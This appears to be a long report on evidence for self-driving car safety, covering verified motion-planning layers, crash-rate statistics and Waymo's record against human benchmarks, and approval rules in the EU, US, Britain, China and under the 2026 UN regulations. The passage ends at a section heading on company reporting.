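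Pek and colleagues tested the layer on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car executed only safe paths, even when its planner was unaware of other road users. BMW was among the study's funders, according to Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?*

The first author's doctoral thesis, Pek (2020), *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, gives more detail. It covers 127 runs on a closed track with a BMW 7 Series, foam dummies and simulated traffic. In some runs, a planner produced random paths towards a dummy car by design, and the layer braked or swerved in time. In a recorded scene from the Munich area, a pedestrian looking at his phone walked into the road. The layer slowed the car for him, but Pek had first removed the assumption that pedestrians do not cross in front of traffic, which would have excluded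 the crossing from the prediction.

Pek also measured how often the layer would intervene in dense traffic. A person drove, and the software checked a plan that held the driver's current input constant for 6 s. On the 21-minute drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed.

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
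| Uncertain measurements | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian stepped into the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find a path | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The failure rate of 1.6% amounts to almost five failed checks a minute, and more than half of these failures were false alarms. Better rules and maps would remove many of the false alarms. The thesis counts every passed check as correct because it met the layer's own specification, so this drive shows how cautious the layer is but is not independent evidence that it is safe.

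### A simple checker for a complex planner

Pek's layer resembles the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The proof has to cover only the monitor and the safe controller, so a maker can retrain the high-performance controller without redoing the proof.

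The monitor must switch to the safe controller early enough for it to succeed. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) derives a switching rule for a car that has to pull over at a set point. The complex controller may keep control only if the car could accelerate fully for two more control cycles and still stop comfortably in time. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop. If it can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and each cycle lasts 0.1 s, the safe controller must take over 57 m before the point. The wider pull-over model assumes that other cars keep a constant speed, which is much less realistic than the RSS assumption that they may brake hard.

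The same design suits learned driving models, whose inner workings are too complex to prove safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that the public evidence for such models consists mostly of benchmark results and that practical systems will probably need checks that run while the car is driving. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using tests to set the monitor's thresholds and proofs to supply its safety constraints.

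In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues attached such a checker to TransFuser v6, a learned driving model. The checker has five rules, covering obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering. It replaces any command that breaks a rule with the closest permitted one. The researchers tested it in the CARLA simulator on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of rare hazards.

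| Share of routes | Model alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cleanly, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Completed cleanly, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Hit a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Hit a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Hit a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

This is a large improvement for a module that needs no training, but the car still crashed fairly often. The guard gets much of its information about the scene from the network it is checking, so both can miss the same object unless the radar detects it. The guard also cannot plan a new path, so when the planner steered into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car there. The benchmark counts this as a timeout, but on a real road it could lead to a head-on crash.

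Other experiments have similar gaps. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the safe controller receives the true positions of all other vehicles from the simulator, which no real car has. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a model's path matches its written description of the manoeuvre. This can expose an inconsistent model, but a path can match its description and still be dangerous.

### When the planner runs outside the car

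Some researchers want to move heavy computing from the car to a nearby server. The wireless link lengthens the response time, so the car needs a longer gap. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) measured simulated response times of 0.319 s with the planner on board and 0.450 s with it on a server. Switching back to the on-board planner took another 0.054 s.

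They added a third state, "guarded", between safe and dangerous. A guarded gap is too short for the server's response time but long enough if the car switches back first. With both cars at 30 m/s and the other values from the first worked example, the states would be:

| Gap | State | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 55.8 m or more | Safe | On the server |
| 52.0 to 55.8 m | Guarded | On the server, with the on-board planner on standby |
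| Less than 52.0 m | Dangerous | On board, and the car brakes |

Keeping the on-board planner on standby cut the switching time from 96 ms to 54 ms. In eight drives on public roads, the guarded state avoided an unnecessary switch seven times and gave the car time to prepare for a necessary switch six times. The situation went straight from safe to dangerous four times.

The response times are 99th percentiles, so about one planning cycle in a hundred takes longer. Dehler and colleagues accept that this would happen about once every ten seconds, because the next cycle follows 0.1 s later. That is reasonable for an experiment, but the RSS proof requires a response time that the car never exceeds.

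### Where the guarantee stops

The proofs no longer apply when another road user breaks an assumption, for example by running a red light, or when the car's own brakes deliver less than the assumed minimum. Engineers can allow for more kinds of rule-breaking, but the predicted areas then grow and leave the car less room to drive.

Measurement errors matter just as much. If the car in front is travelling at 27 m/s but the sensors measure 30 m/s, the calculated gap is almost 11 m too short. The researchers in Munich told Tech Briefs that their software addresses only motion planning, and that perception and control also have to be safe.

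A maker can include errors of a known size in the calculation. If each speed may be wrong by 0.5 m/s and the distance by 1 m, using the worst values raises the required gap from 58.4 m to 64.6 m. Pek's layer also starts its predictions from a range of possible positions and speeds, which is why uncertain measurements caused 18 of the failed checks. A maker can count a brief failure to detect a vehicle as extra response time, and allowing 0.3 s raises the gap to 73.7 m.

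Objects out of view need another method. Koschi and Althoff (2020) add "phantom" road users wherever somebody might be hidden and keep the car's path clear of those as well. In their tests with a BMW, this let the car allow for an oncoming vehicle it had not yet detected.

Phantoms do not help when a person is in plain view and the software fails to recognise them, as happened with the woman under Cruise's robotaxi. An undetected person has no predicted area, so even a planner proved correct would not respond to them, whatever safety margins its formulas include. The maker can only estimate how often this happens, as in the earlier example of a vote between three sensors.

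## What crash records from driverless miles show

Once a fleet drives without humans at the wheel, anyone with its mileage and crash reports can calculate how often people get hurt, even though nobody can prove how often the software will fail to detect a pedestrian. Serious crashes are so rare that a fleet must drive a very long way before the result is reliable.

### The arithmetic of rare events

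If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−r·n). That chance falls to 5% when r × n reaches about 3, which gives a simple rule:

death-free miles needed to rule out a rate r, at 95% confidence = 3 / r

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US traffic death rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.26, the rule of three requires about 238 million miles without a death, and each death raises the requirement.

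| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.26 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 238 million |
| 1 | 376 million |
| 2 | 500 million |
| 5 | 834 million |

The best-known version of this calculation is in Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require enough driving to observe about 96 deaths, which is 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. They concluded that developers can't show their cars are safe before release by test driving alone.

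That conclusion still holds for a newcomer, but Waymo's fleet has far outgrown the 100 cars RAND imagined. Waymo added about 50 million driverless miles between April and June 2026, more than twice what RAND's fleet would drive in a year.

Comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles than comparing death rates. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers. At that rate, about 4 million injury-free miles are enough to show with 95% confidence that a driverless vehicle's injury rate is no higher. Schwall and colleagues add that a large difference between two drivers takes fewer miles to detect than a small one.

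*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all used the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection has little force against RAND, because Kalra and Paddock calculated RAND's figure of 275 million miles with an exact formula and used the bell curve only where they expected more than 30 failures.

### When the software changes

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that a car would need to drive 30 million miles to show that it matches human drivers, and 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer. They assumed a human rate of one death per million hours and a speed of 30 mph. These distances are too short for 95% confidence, because a car that causes one death per million hours on average still has a 37% chance of completing its first million without one. The rule above would triple both distances. Shalev-Shwartz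 and colleagues also argued that the count must start again after a change to even one line of the planning code, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure.

Taken strictly, Mobileye's argument means that a regularly updated fleet can never have a record. Waymo pools data from all its software releases and points out that researchers who study automatic emergency braking pool data from several manufacturers. Pooling measures the service's average performance, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose a release doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes, which has averaged 0.67 per million miles. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have about 21 injury crashes in four weeks instead of 11. The increase would be obvious in the data for those weeks alone, but Waymo's pooled advantage over human drivers would shrink by only about one percentage point. Four weeks of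 driving would be too little to reveal a change in the rate of deaths, so Mobileye's argument is still strong for deaths.

A reliability researcher gave a different reply in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list. The researcher argued that RAND's calculation leaves out everything about a car except its mileage, whereas developers have reasons for confidence before the first driverless trip. If engineers think a car's death rate is either 0.2 or 2 per 100 million miles, and are 90% sure of the lower rate, 100 million miles without a death should make them 98% sure. If they start at 50%, the same record should make them only 86% sure. The researcher's later work allows for changes to the car. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on the starting confidence, which a manufacturer has an incentive to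 overstate.

Other researchers would replace many of the miles with simulation. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, used a learning algorithm to search for pedestrian crossings in which the car violates the RSS distance, much as Corso and colleagues did. They report the share of scenarios the car passes, which can't substitute for a crash rate without weights like those of Feng and colleagues.

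### Waymo's record, from one million miles to 271 million

Waymo's first study, *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, covered one million driverless miles in California and Arizona. There were no reported injuries, and two collisions were serious enough to compare with a national database of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. These were too few events to give a useful rate.

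The next study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), covered 7.14 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, up to October 2023. It found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 2.80, a reduction of 80%. The rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. Waymo (2023) had first announced reductions of 85% and 57%. The injury figure is based on about four crashes, where human drivers would have had 20 over the same distance. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. In Phoenix alone, the difference in injury crashes was not statistically significant.

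Later updates have changed the headline figures surprisingly little. The table gives the reduction compared with human drivers in the same areas.

| Driverless miles | Data up to | Serious injury or death | Airbag in any vehicle | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | | | 80% |
| 44 million (Phoenix and San Francisco) | December 2024 | | 83% | |
| 56.7 million | January 2025 | 85% | | |
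| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220 million | March 2026 | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The 44-million-mile row is from Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, which reports 13 airbag crashes, compared with an expected 78. The rows for December 2025 and March 2026 are from Waymo's own announcements.

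In the latest analysis, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. With this many crashes, the margin of error from chance is small, putting the reduction between 79% and 85%, so any serious error must be in the human benchmark. Waymo's rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco's 90% reduction therefore comes more from the high human rate there than from unusually good driving by Waymo.

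The reductions also differ by type of crash.

| Injury crashes | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Sideswipe and similar | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |

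Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In most of Waymo's rear-end crashes, another vehicle hits the robotaxi. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more severe rear-end crashes of all American operators and found that automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every rear-end crash between them has one driver who hits and one who is hit. A car that brakes abruptly can still contribute to being hit from behind. Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact, but that evidence is indirect.

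### Building the human benchmark

Differences in reporting can badly distort comparisons of crash rates. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* calculated that test cars crashed once every 42,017 miles up to March 2017, about twelve times as often as conventional cars, which crashed once every 500,000 miles or so. But California required companies to report damage of any amount, while human drivers don't report most minor crashes. Even now, in 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports to the federal government, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changes by as much as 1 mph.

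Waymo avoids most of this problem by comparing injuries and airbag deployments instead of all contacts. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are still never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The estimate is national and may not suit every city. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

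Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its crash rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles among human drivers, not the rate of crashes. In 2022, Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the figure for crashes would make any robotaxi fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

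To compare robotaxis with human drivers on similar roads, Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't correct for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the comparison understates their advantage. Neither the robotaxi data nor the human data include much driving in snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' warning that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

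Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among 167 driverless crashes, somebody was injured in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with passengers, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human drivers' crashes. If every Waymo had carried passengers and Jang's percentages applied, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 72%. Removing the correction for unreported crashes as well would leave about 59%. These rough figures suggest that neither empty cars nor unreported crashes could explain the whole difference. A Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

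Waymo counts every crash in which its moving or stopped car made contact, whoever was to blame. It leaves out crashes involving its legally parked cars and crashes its cars may have helped cause without contact, because police data on human drivers exclude the same kinds of crashes. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and the two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison does not count the robotaxi's part in the crash.

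The benchmark also covers all drivers, so the result shows that Waymo has a better crash record than the traffic it replaces. That is a lower standard than the "careful and competent" driver in the UN and British rules.

### Insurance claims

Liability claims come closer to measuring blame, since people usually claim against the party they hold responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies. In one, covering 3.8 million miles, the rate of property-damage claims was 76% lower than for human drivers, and there were no bodily-injury claims.

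The second study covered 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's property claims were 88% lower and its injury claims 92% lower than those of human drivers overall. Compared with human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that people in newer cars cause about a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so the age of the cars explains only a little of Waymo's advantage.

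### What outsiders found

Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies above, and Waymo helped with the Swiss Re study. It publishes its mileage, crash identifiers and benchmark data so others can repeat the calculation.

The strongest outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. The researchers counted only those crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

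The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. The measure also requires someone to judge whether a hypothetical driver would have called the police. Because Waymo's sensors are expensive, minor collisions may exceed the damage threshold, which would make its cars look worse.

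Two other studies are harder to use. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's in San Francisco, but it covered only about a million Waymo miles and three-quarters of a million Cruise miles. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* found, according to Jang's summary, that automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human-driven ones in most matched situations but 5.25 times as many at dawn or dusk. Its data mix driverless systems with driver assistance, so the result may mostly reflect driver assistance.

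Outsiders still depend on what the companies write. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the operators' written accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only 7. Jang therefore used the contact points to determine which vehicle hit the other.

### Deaths and serious injuries

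Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars were in three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have been in about 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is between roughly 85% and 99%, so the evidence of fewer serious injuries is strong overall, but it is much weaker for single cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, and about one time in seven they would have had none. Waymo counts a case as unknown when it can't obtain the police report, and even one missed serious crash would noticeably change a total of three.

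Crashes after June show how quickly such a small count can change. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that in July a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved across the road and struck a Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a crash in Phoenix on 16 November, in which a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries. Neither account suggests that a Waymo did anything wrong, but if police class both crashes as serious, Waymo's method would add three crashed vehicles, doubling the total. The reduction would still be about 92% if there were no other serious crashes.

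There is not yet enough data to draw conclusions about deaths. Waymo says so itself and doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category. At the national average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance Waymo has driven would have produced 3.4 deaths. Only a record with no deaths would show a rate below that average, and only barely. The average is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved.

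The wait may be shorter than the centuries RAND estimated. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the average of 1.26 per 100 million miles, it would have almost a nine-in-ten chance of showing, after 500 million miles, that its rate was below average by any amount. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance in the second half of 2027.

### What other operators publish

American law requires every operator to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, between 2021 and 2024 that people would probably have reported to the police, including some with a safety driver aboard. Zoox's ten crashes would be an excellent record over 10 million miles but more than twice the human rate over one million. A crash count without mileage mostly reflects how much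 a company drives. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an early analysis of Californian test reports, found a correlation of 0.73 between monthly accidents and miles.

Tesla's last clear figure for unsupervised driving was just over one million miles. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin would have about three injury crashes over that distance. If Tesla had none, that would be just enough evidence of an improvement over human drivers, but a single injury crash would make it insufficient. Baidu doesn't report its driverless distance separately, so even a complete list of its crashes wouldn't be enough to calculate a driverless crash rate.

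Comparisons between companies in the federal files can also mislead, because companies fill in the reports differently. Waymo enters "none" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "none" in the reports for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. A researcher who treated those results as the record of driverless cars in general would be describing almost only Waymo.

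### Why disengagements are a poor measure

Before driverless services existed, journalists and investors often ranked companies by disengagements, times when a safety driver took over from the system. Disengagements happen far more often than crashes, so a company can record many in a few thousand miles.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give two reasons to distrust disengagement rates. First, a car tested on empty roads needs little help, so a company with one disengagement in 10,000 suburban miles may have worse software than a company with ten disengagements in 10,000 downtown miles. Second, near misses may not predict the rare, difficult crashes that matter most. A car could need help every day with double-parked vans, which it handles safely but slowly, and never need help with a pedestrian lying in the road because it has not met one yet.

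The number of takeovers also depends on the test driver, since a nervous driver takes over early and often. A company can lower the number by telling its drivers to wait longer, but that makes the tests more dangerous without improving the software. It is more useful to know what would have happened without the takeover, which Schwall and colleagues tried to work out by simulation.

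## Approval, monitoring after release and recalls

A fleet builds up a crash record only after it has permission to drive, so whoever grants that permission has to rely on weaker evidence. In the EU, Japan and China, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. American makers certify their own vehicles, and the government steps in afterwards if it finds a defect. Britain is preparing an authorisation for self-driving vehicles in addition to ordinary vehicle approval.

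| Place | What the company submits | Who checks it | What can stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Documents on the system, its safety concept and the company's safety management | A national approval authority or its technical service | Refusal or withdrawal of approval |
| Japan | Vehicle documents, and a plan for running the service | The transport ministry for the vehicle, the prefecture's public safety commission for the service | Refusal or suspension by either |
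| United States | Nothing before sale, unless the vehicle needs an exemption | NHTSA, mostly after sale, and some states | A recall, the end of an exemption or the loss of a state permit |
| Britain (planned) | Evidence that the vehicle drives itself safely and legally, and that a suitable company answers for it | The transport department | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal of authorisation |
| China (from July 2027) | A safety dossier and records of the company's safety processes | The industry ministry, with outside test laboratories | Refusal of type approval |

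A vehicle approval from one EU country is valid in all of them, but each country still controls its own traffic law and local transport services. Japan also separates vehicle approval from service permits. Since 2023, a company has needed both to run a level 4 service there.

### Europe's limit of 1,500 cars

The EU has allowed driverless vehicles since 2022 under a small-series scheme, which limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. At that rate, a company would need almost three years to register a fleet as large as Waymo's. In March 2026 the European Commission lifted the limit for automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a handover point and it parks itself. The Commission reasoned that makers already had systems ready for large-scale production, and that UN rules on steering and brakes now covered cars that people can also drive manually. The limit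 still applies to driverless taxis and shuttles.

The Commission added parking tests at the same time. The car must stop for objects just beyond a bend, near the top and bottom of ramps, and in the middle of a parking space. A car that obeys the general limit of 30 km/h can still fail the first test. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 30 km/h needs 10 m to stop. If a pillar limits its view to 5 m, it can drive at no more than about 19 km/h, so the maker has to choose a top speed that suits the building. The maker alone is responsible for compliance, even if the car relies on the car park's sensors.

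The choice of test object is a weakness. The test uses the "smallest relevant object", which the Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, as specified by the maker. A system that can't detect a crawling toddler could in principle be tested with a dummy the size of a five-year-old. Another clause still requires the car to avoid every collision with road users in its direction of travel. The approval authority also sets the pass marks and may add tests, so a careful authority would notice the gap, but a less careful one might miss it and grant an approval that counts across the EU.

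### American self-certification and exemptions

American federal standards specify what a vehicle's brakes, lights and mirrors must do. No federal safety rule covered automated driving itself in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can therefore use new driving software without federal approval, which allowed Waymo to build a fleet of thousands. A state can stop a fleet faster than federal regulators can, by suspending its permits. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash of October 2023.

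A vehicle without manual controls is harder to certify because several standards are written for vehicles with somebody at the wheel. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox initially self-certified it, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that certification was valid. In August 2025 the agency closed the inquiry and granted an exemption for demonstrations on public roads, and Zoox agreed to withdraw its statements that the vehicle met every standard. The general exemption, which a maker can use for commercial vehicles, covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for up to two years, and the maker usually has to show that overall safety doesn't decrease. NHTSA has also investigated Tesla's Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals.

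As a result, a manufacturer needs federal approval to remove a mirror but not to rewrite the software that controls how the car crosses a junction.

### Authorisation in Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle qualifies for authorisation if it can drive itself safely and legally, in stated places and conditions, without anybody monitoring it. Each authorisation names a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge of the vehicle, it also needs a licensed operator. A taxi-like service needs a permit issued with the consent of the local licensing authority.

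The government can fine the company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. These offences are useful in any system that relies on what companies disclose. None of this has been tried, because the scheme can't start until Parliament has dealt with the safety principles, which are still in draft.

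### China's mandatory standard

China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). It covers cars, buses and lorries but not automated parking (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). The industry ministry had conditionally approved two level 3 models before the standard was finalised (Cheng, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

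To approve a system, officials review the company's ability to manage safety, audit its safety dossier, and have an outside body run confirmatory tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a briefing for European companies, notes that the Chinese standard goes further than the UN text by adding test scenarios based on Chinese traffic. The outside tests are a strength because the company doesn't choose how to run them.

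A draft revision of China's traffic law would also require vehicles to pass a separate test of whether they obey traffic rules, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. Makers would be responsible for violations that happen while the system is driving, unless they could prove that the violations were unrelated to the system. The authorities could order a maker to suspend or recall a risky system. The draft had its first reading in August 2026 and isn't yet law.

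### What the UN voted for in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two texts with much the same technical content but different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for national rules and falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada.

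Neither text binds any maker yet. The United Nations sent Regulation 185 to governments on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the agreement's parties object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, about 30 January 2027. It won't apply in countries that objected, and others may accept it but delay applying it. François Guichard, the secretary of the working party that prepared the rules, also gave January 2027 as the target in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News expected the regulation to enter into force about a month after the vote, which was far too early.

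Each country has to act for the global technical regulation to take effect there. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of such a text, and to notify the forum if it finds that it can't. Sidley, an American law firm, thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. Federal law requires American vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to present a convincing safety case doesn't meet either requirement.

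### General duties and three kinds of check

Most of the driving requirements are general. Under the January draft, which Sidley quotes, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and try to reduce the severity of a crash it can't avoid. The draft has no quantitative performance requirements like those in Regulation 157, such as a minimum gap or a limit on how hard the driver behind can be made to brake.

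The authority audits the company's safety management system, reviews the safety case, and runs tests to confirm that the car behaves as the safety case claims. To check a claim that false braking is rare, for example, testers could send the car under a gantry of their choosing. Such a test can expose a false claim, but a few successful runs provide almost no evidence about an event that should happen only once in 200,000 hours.

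The authority may also examine the maker's simulator, because a safety case can depend on millions of simulated miles. Under the draft, the maker must explain the limits of its simulation tools and show that they are credible. If the authority has doubts, it may require a demonstration or more tests.

Under mutual recognition, countries rely heavily on the authority that first assesses a car. In January, Switzerland asked whether the section on the powers of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. Britain replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country with a thorough inspectorate could therefore have to accept a car based on another country's assessment of a long and technical safety case. Australia, which belongs to the 1958 agreement, doesn't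 issue approvals.

Each car must carry a data recorder so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. A May 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the recorder to keep images from 7 s before a trigger to 7 s after it. In the Cruise crash, a recording triggered when the robotaxi hit the woman would have included the Nissan hitting her 2.9 s earlier. But the robotaxi came to rest 8.8 s after hitting her, so the images would have ended while it was still dragging her. A recorder that kept running until the car had stopped would be better for crashes like this one.

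The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals can comply with them. Non-binding guidance on how to apply the new rules is nearly finished. The working party approved it in September and then revised it, and final adoption is due in 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

### The argument over flexible rules

Supporters of the general approach point out that one text has to cover a motorway lorry, a parking system and a city taxi. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads the university's research on safe autonomy, welcomes the rules as neutral about technology and use. He expects them to prevent the fragmented approaches that have made extra work for developers. Numerical requirements also go out of date or get applied to situations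 they don't suit. The duty not to cause a collision covers both a car cutting in on a divided motorway and an oncoming car on a country road, but the cut-in formula in Regulation 157 helps only with the first.

Critics can reply that the rules require a lot of paperwork and little driving skill. Under Regulation 157, an inspector can measure whether a lane change forced the driver behind to brake harder than 3.0 m/s², but under the general rules the inspector has to judge whether the maker's own limit is reasonable. A duty not to cause a collision also leaves room for dispute about cause, such as when a robotaxi brakes without reason and a tailgating driver hits it.

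The critics are right about common manoeuvres. Regulators already have workable figures for following, lane changes and cut-ins on motorways, and could use them as a minimum. It is hard to avoid leaving rarer situations to the safety case, because nobody can write a formula for each one. The two approaches seem compatible, since China's standard builds more detailed requirements on the same base.

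In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. Changes to the rules are already on the way. In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC asked for a clarification about returning control to a person. Under their proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, some systems could begin to switch off only after assessing that the user was available to drive. Without the clarification, a maker might think the system had to switch off whenever the user asked, even if the user was in no state to take over.

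NHTSA submitted a paper to the same October meeting. The paper's possible chapters include roadworks, emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash (GlobalAutoRegs). These topics seem to match the problems seen in American cities since 2023. In November, seven parties, including the United States, China and the EU, proposed to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

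### What companies must report, and how fast

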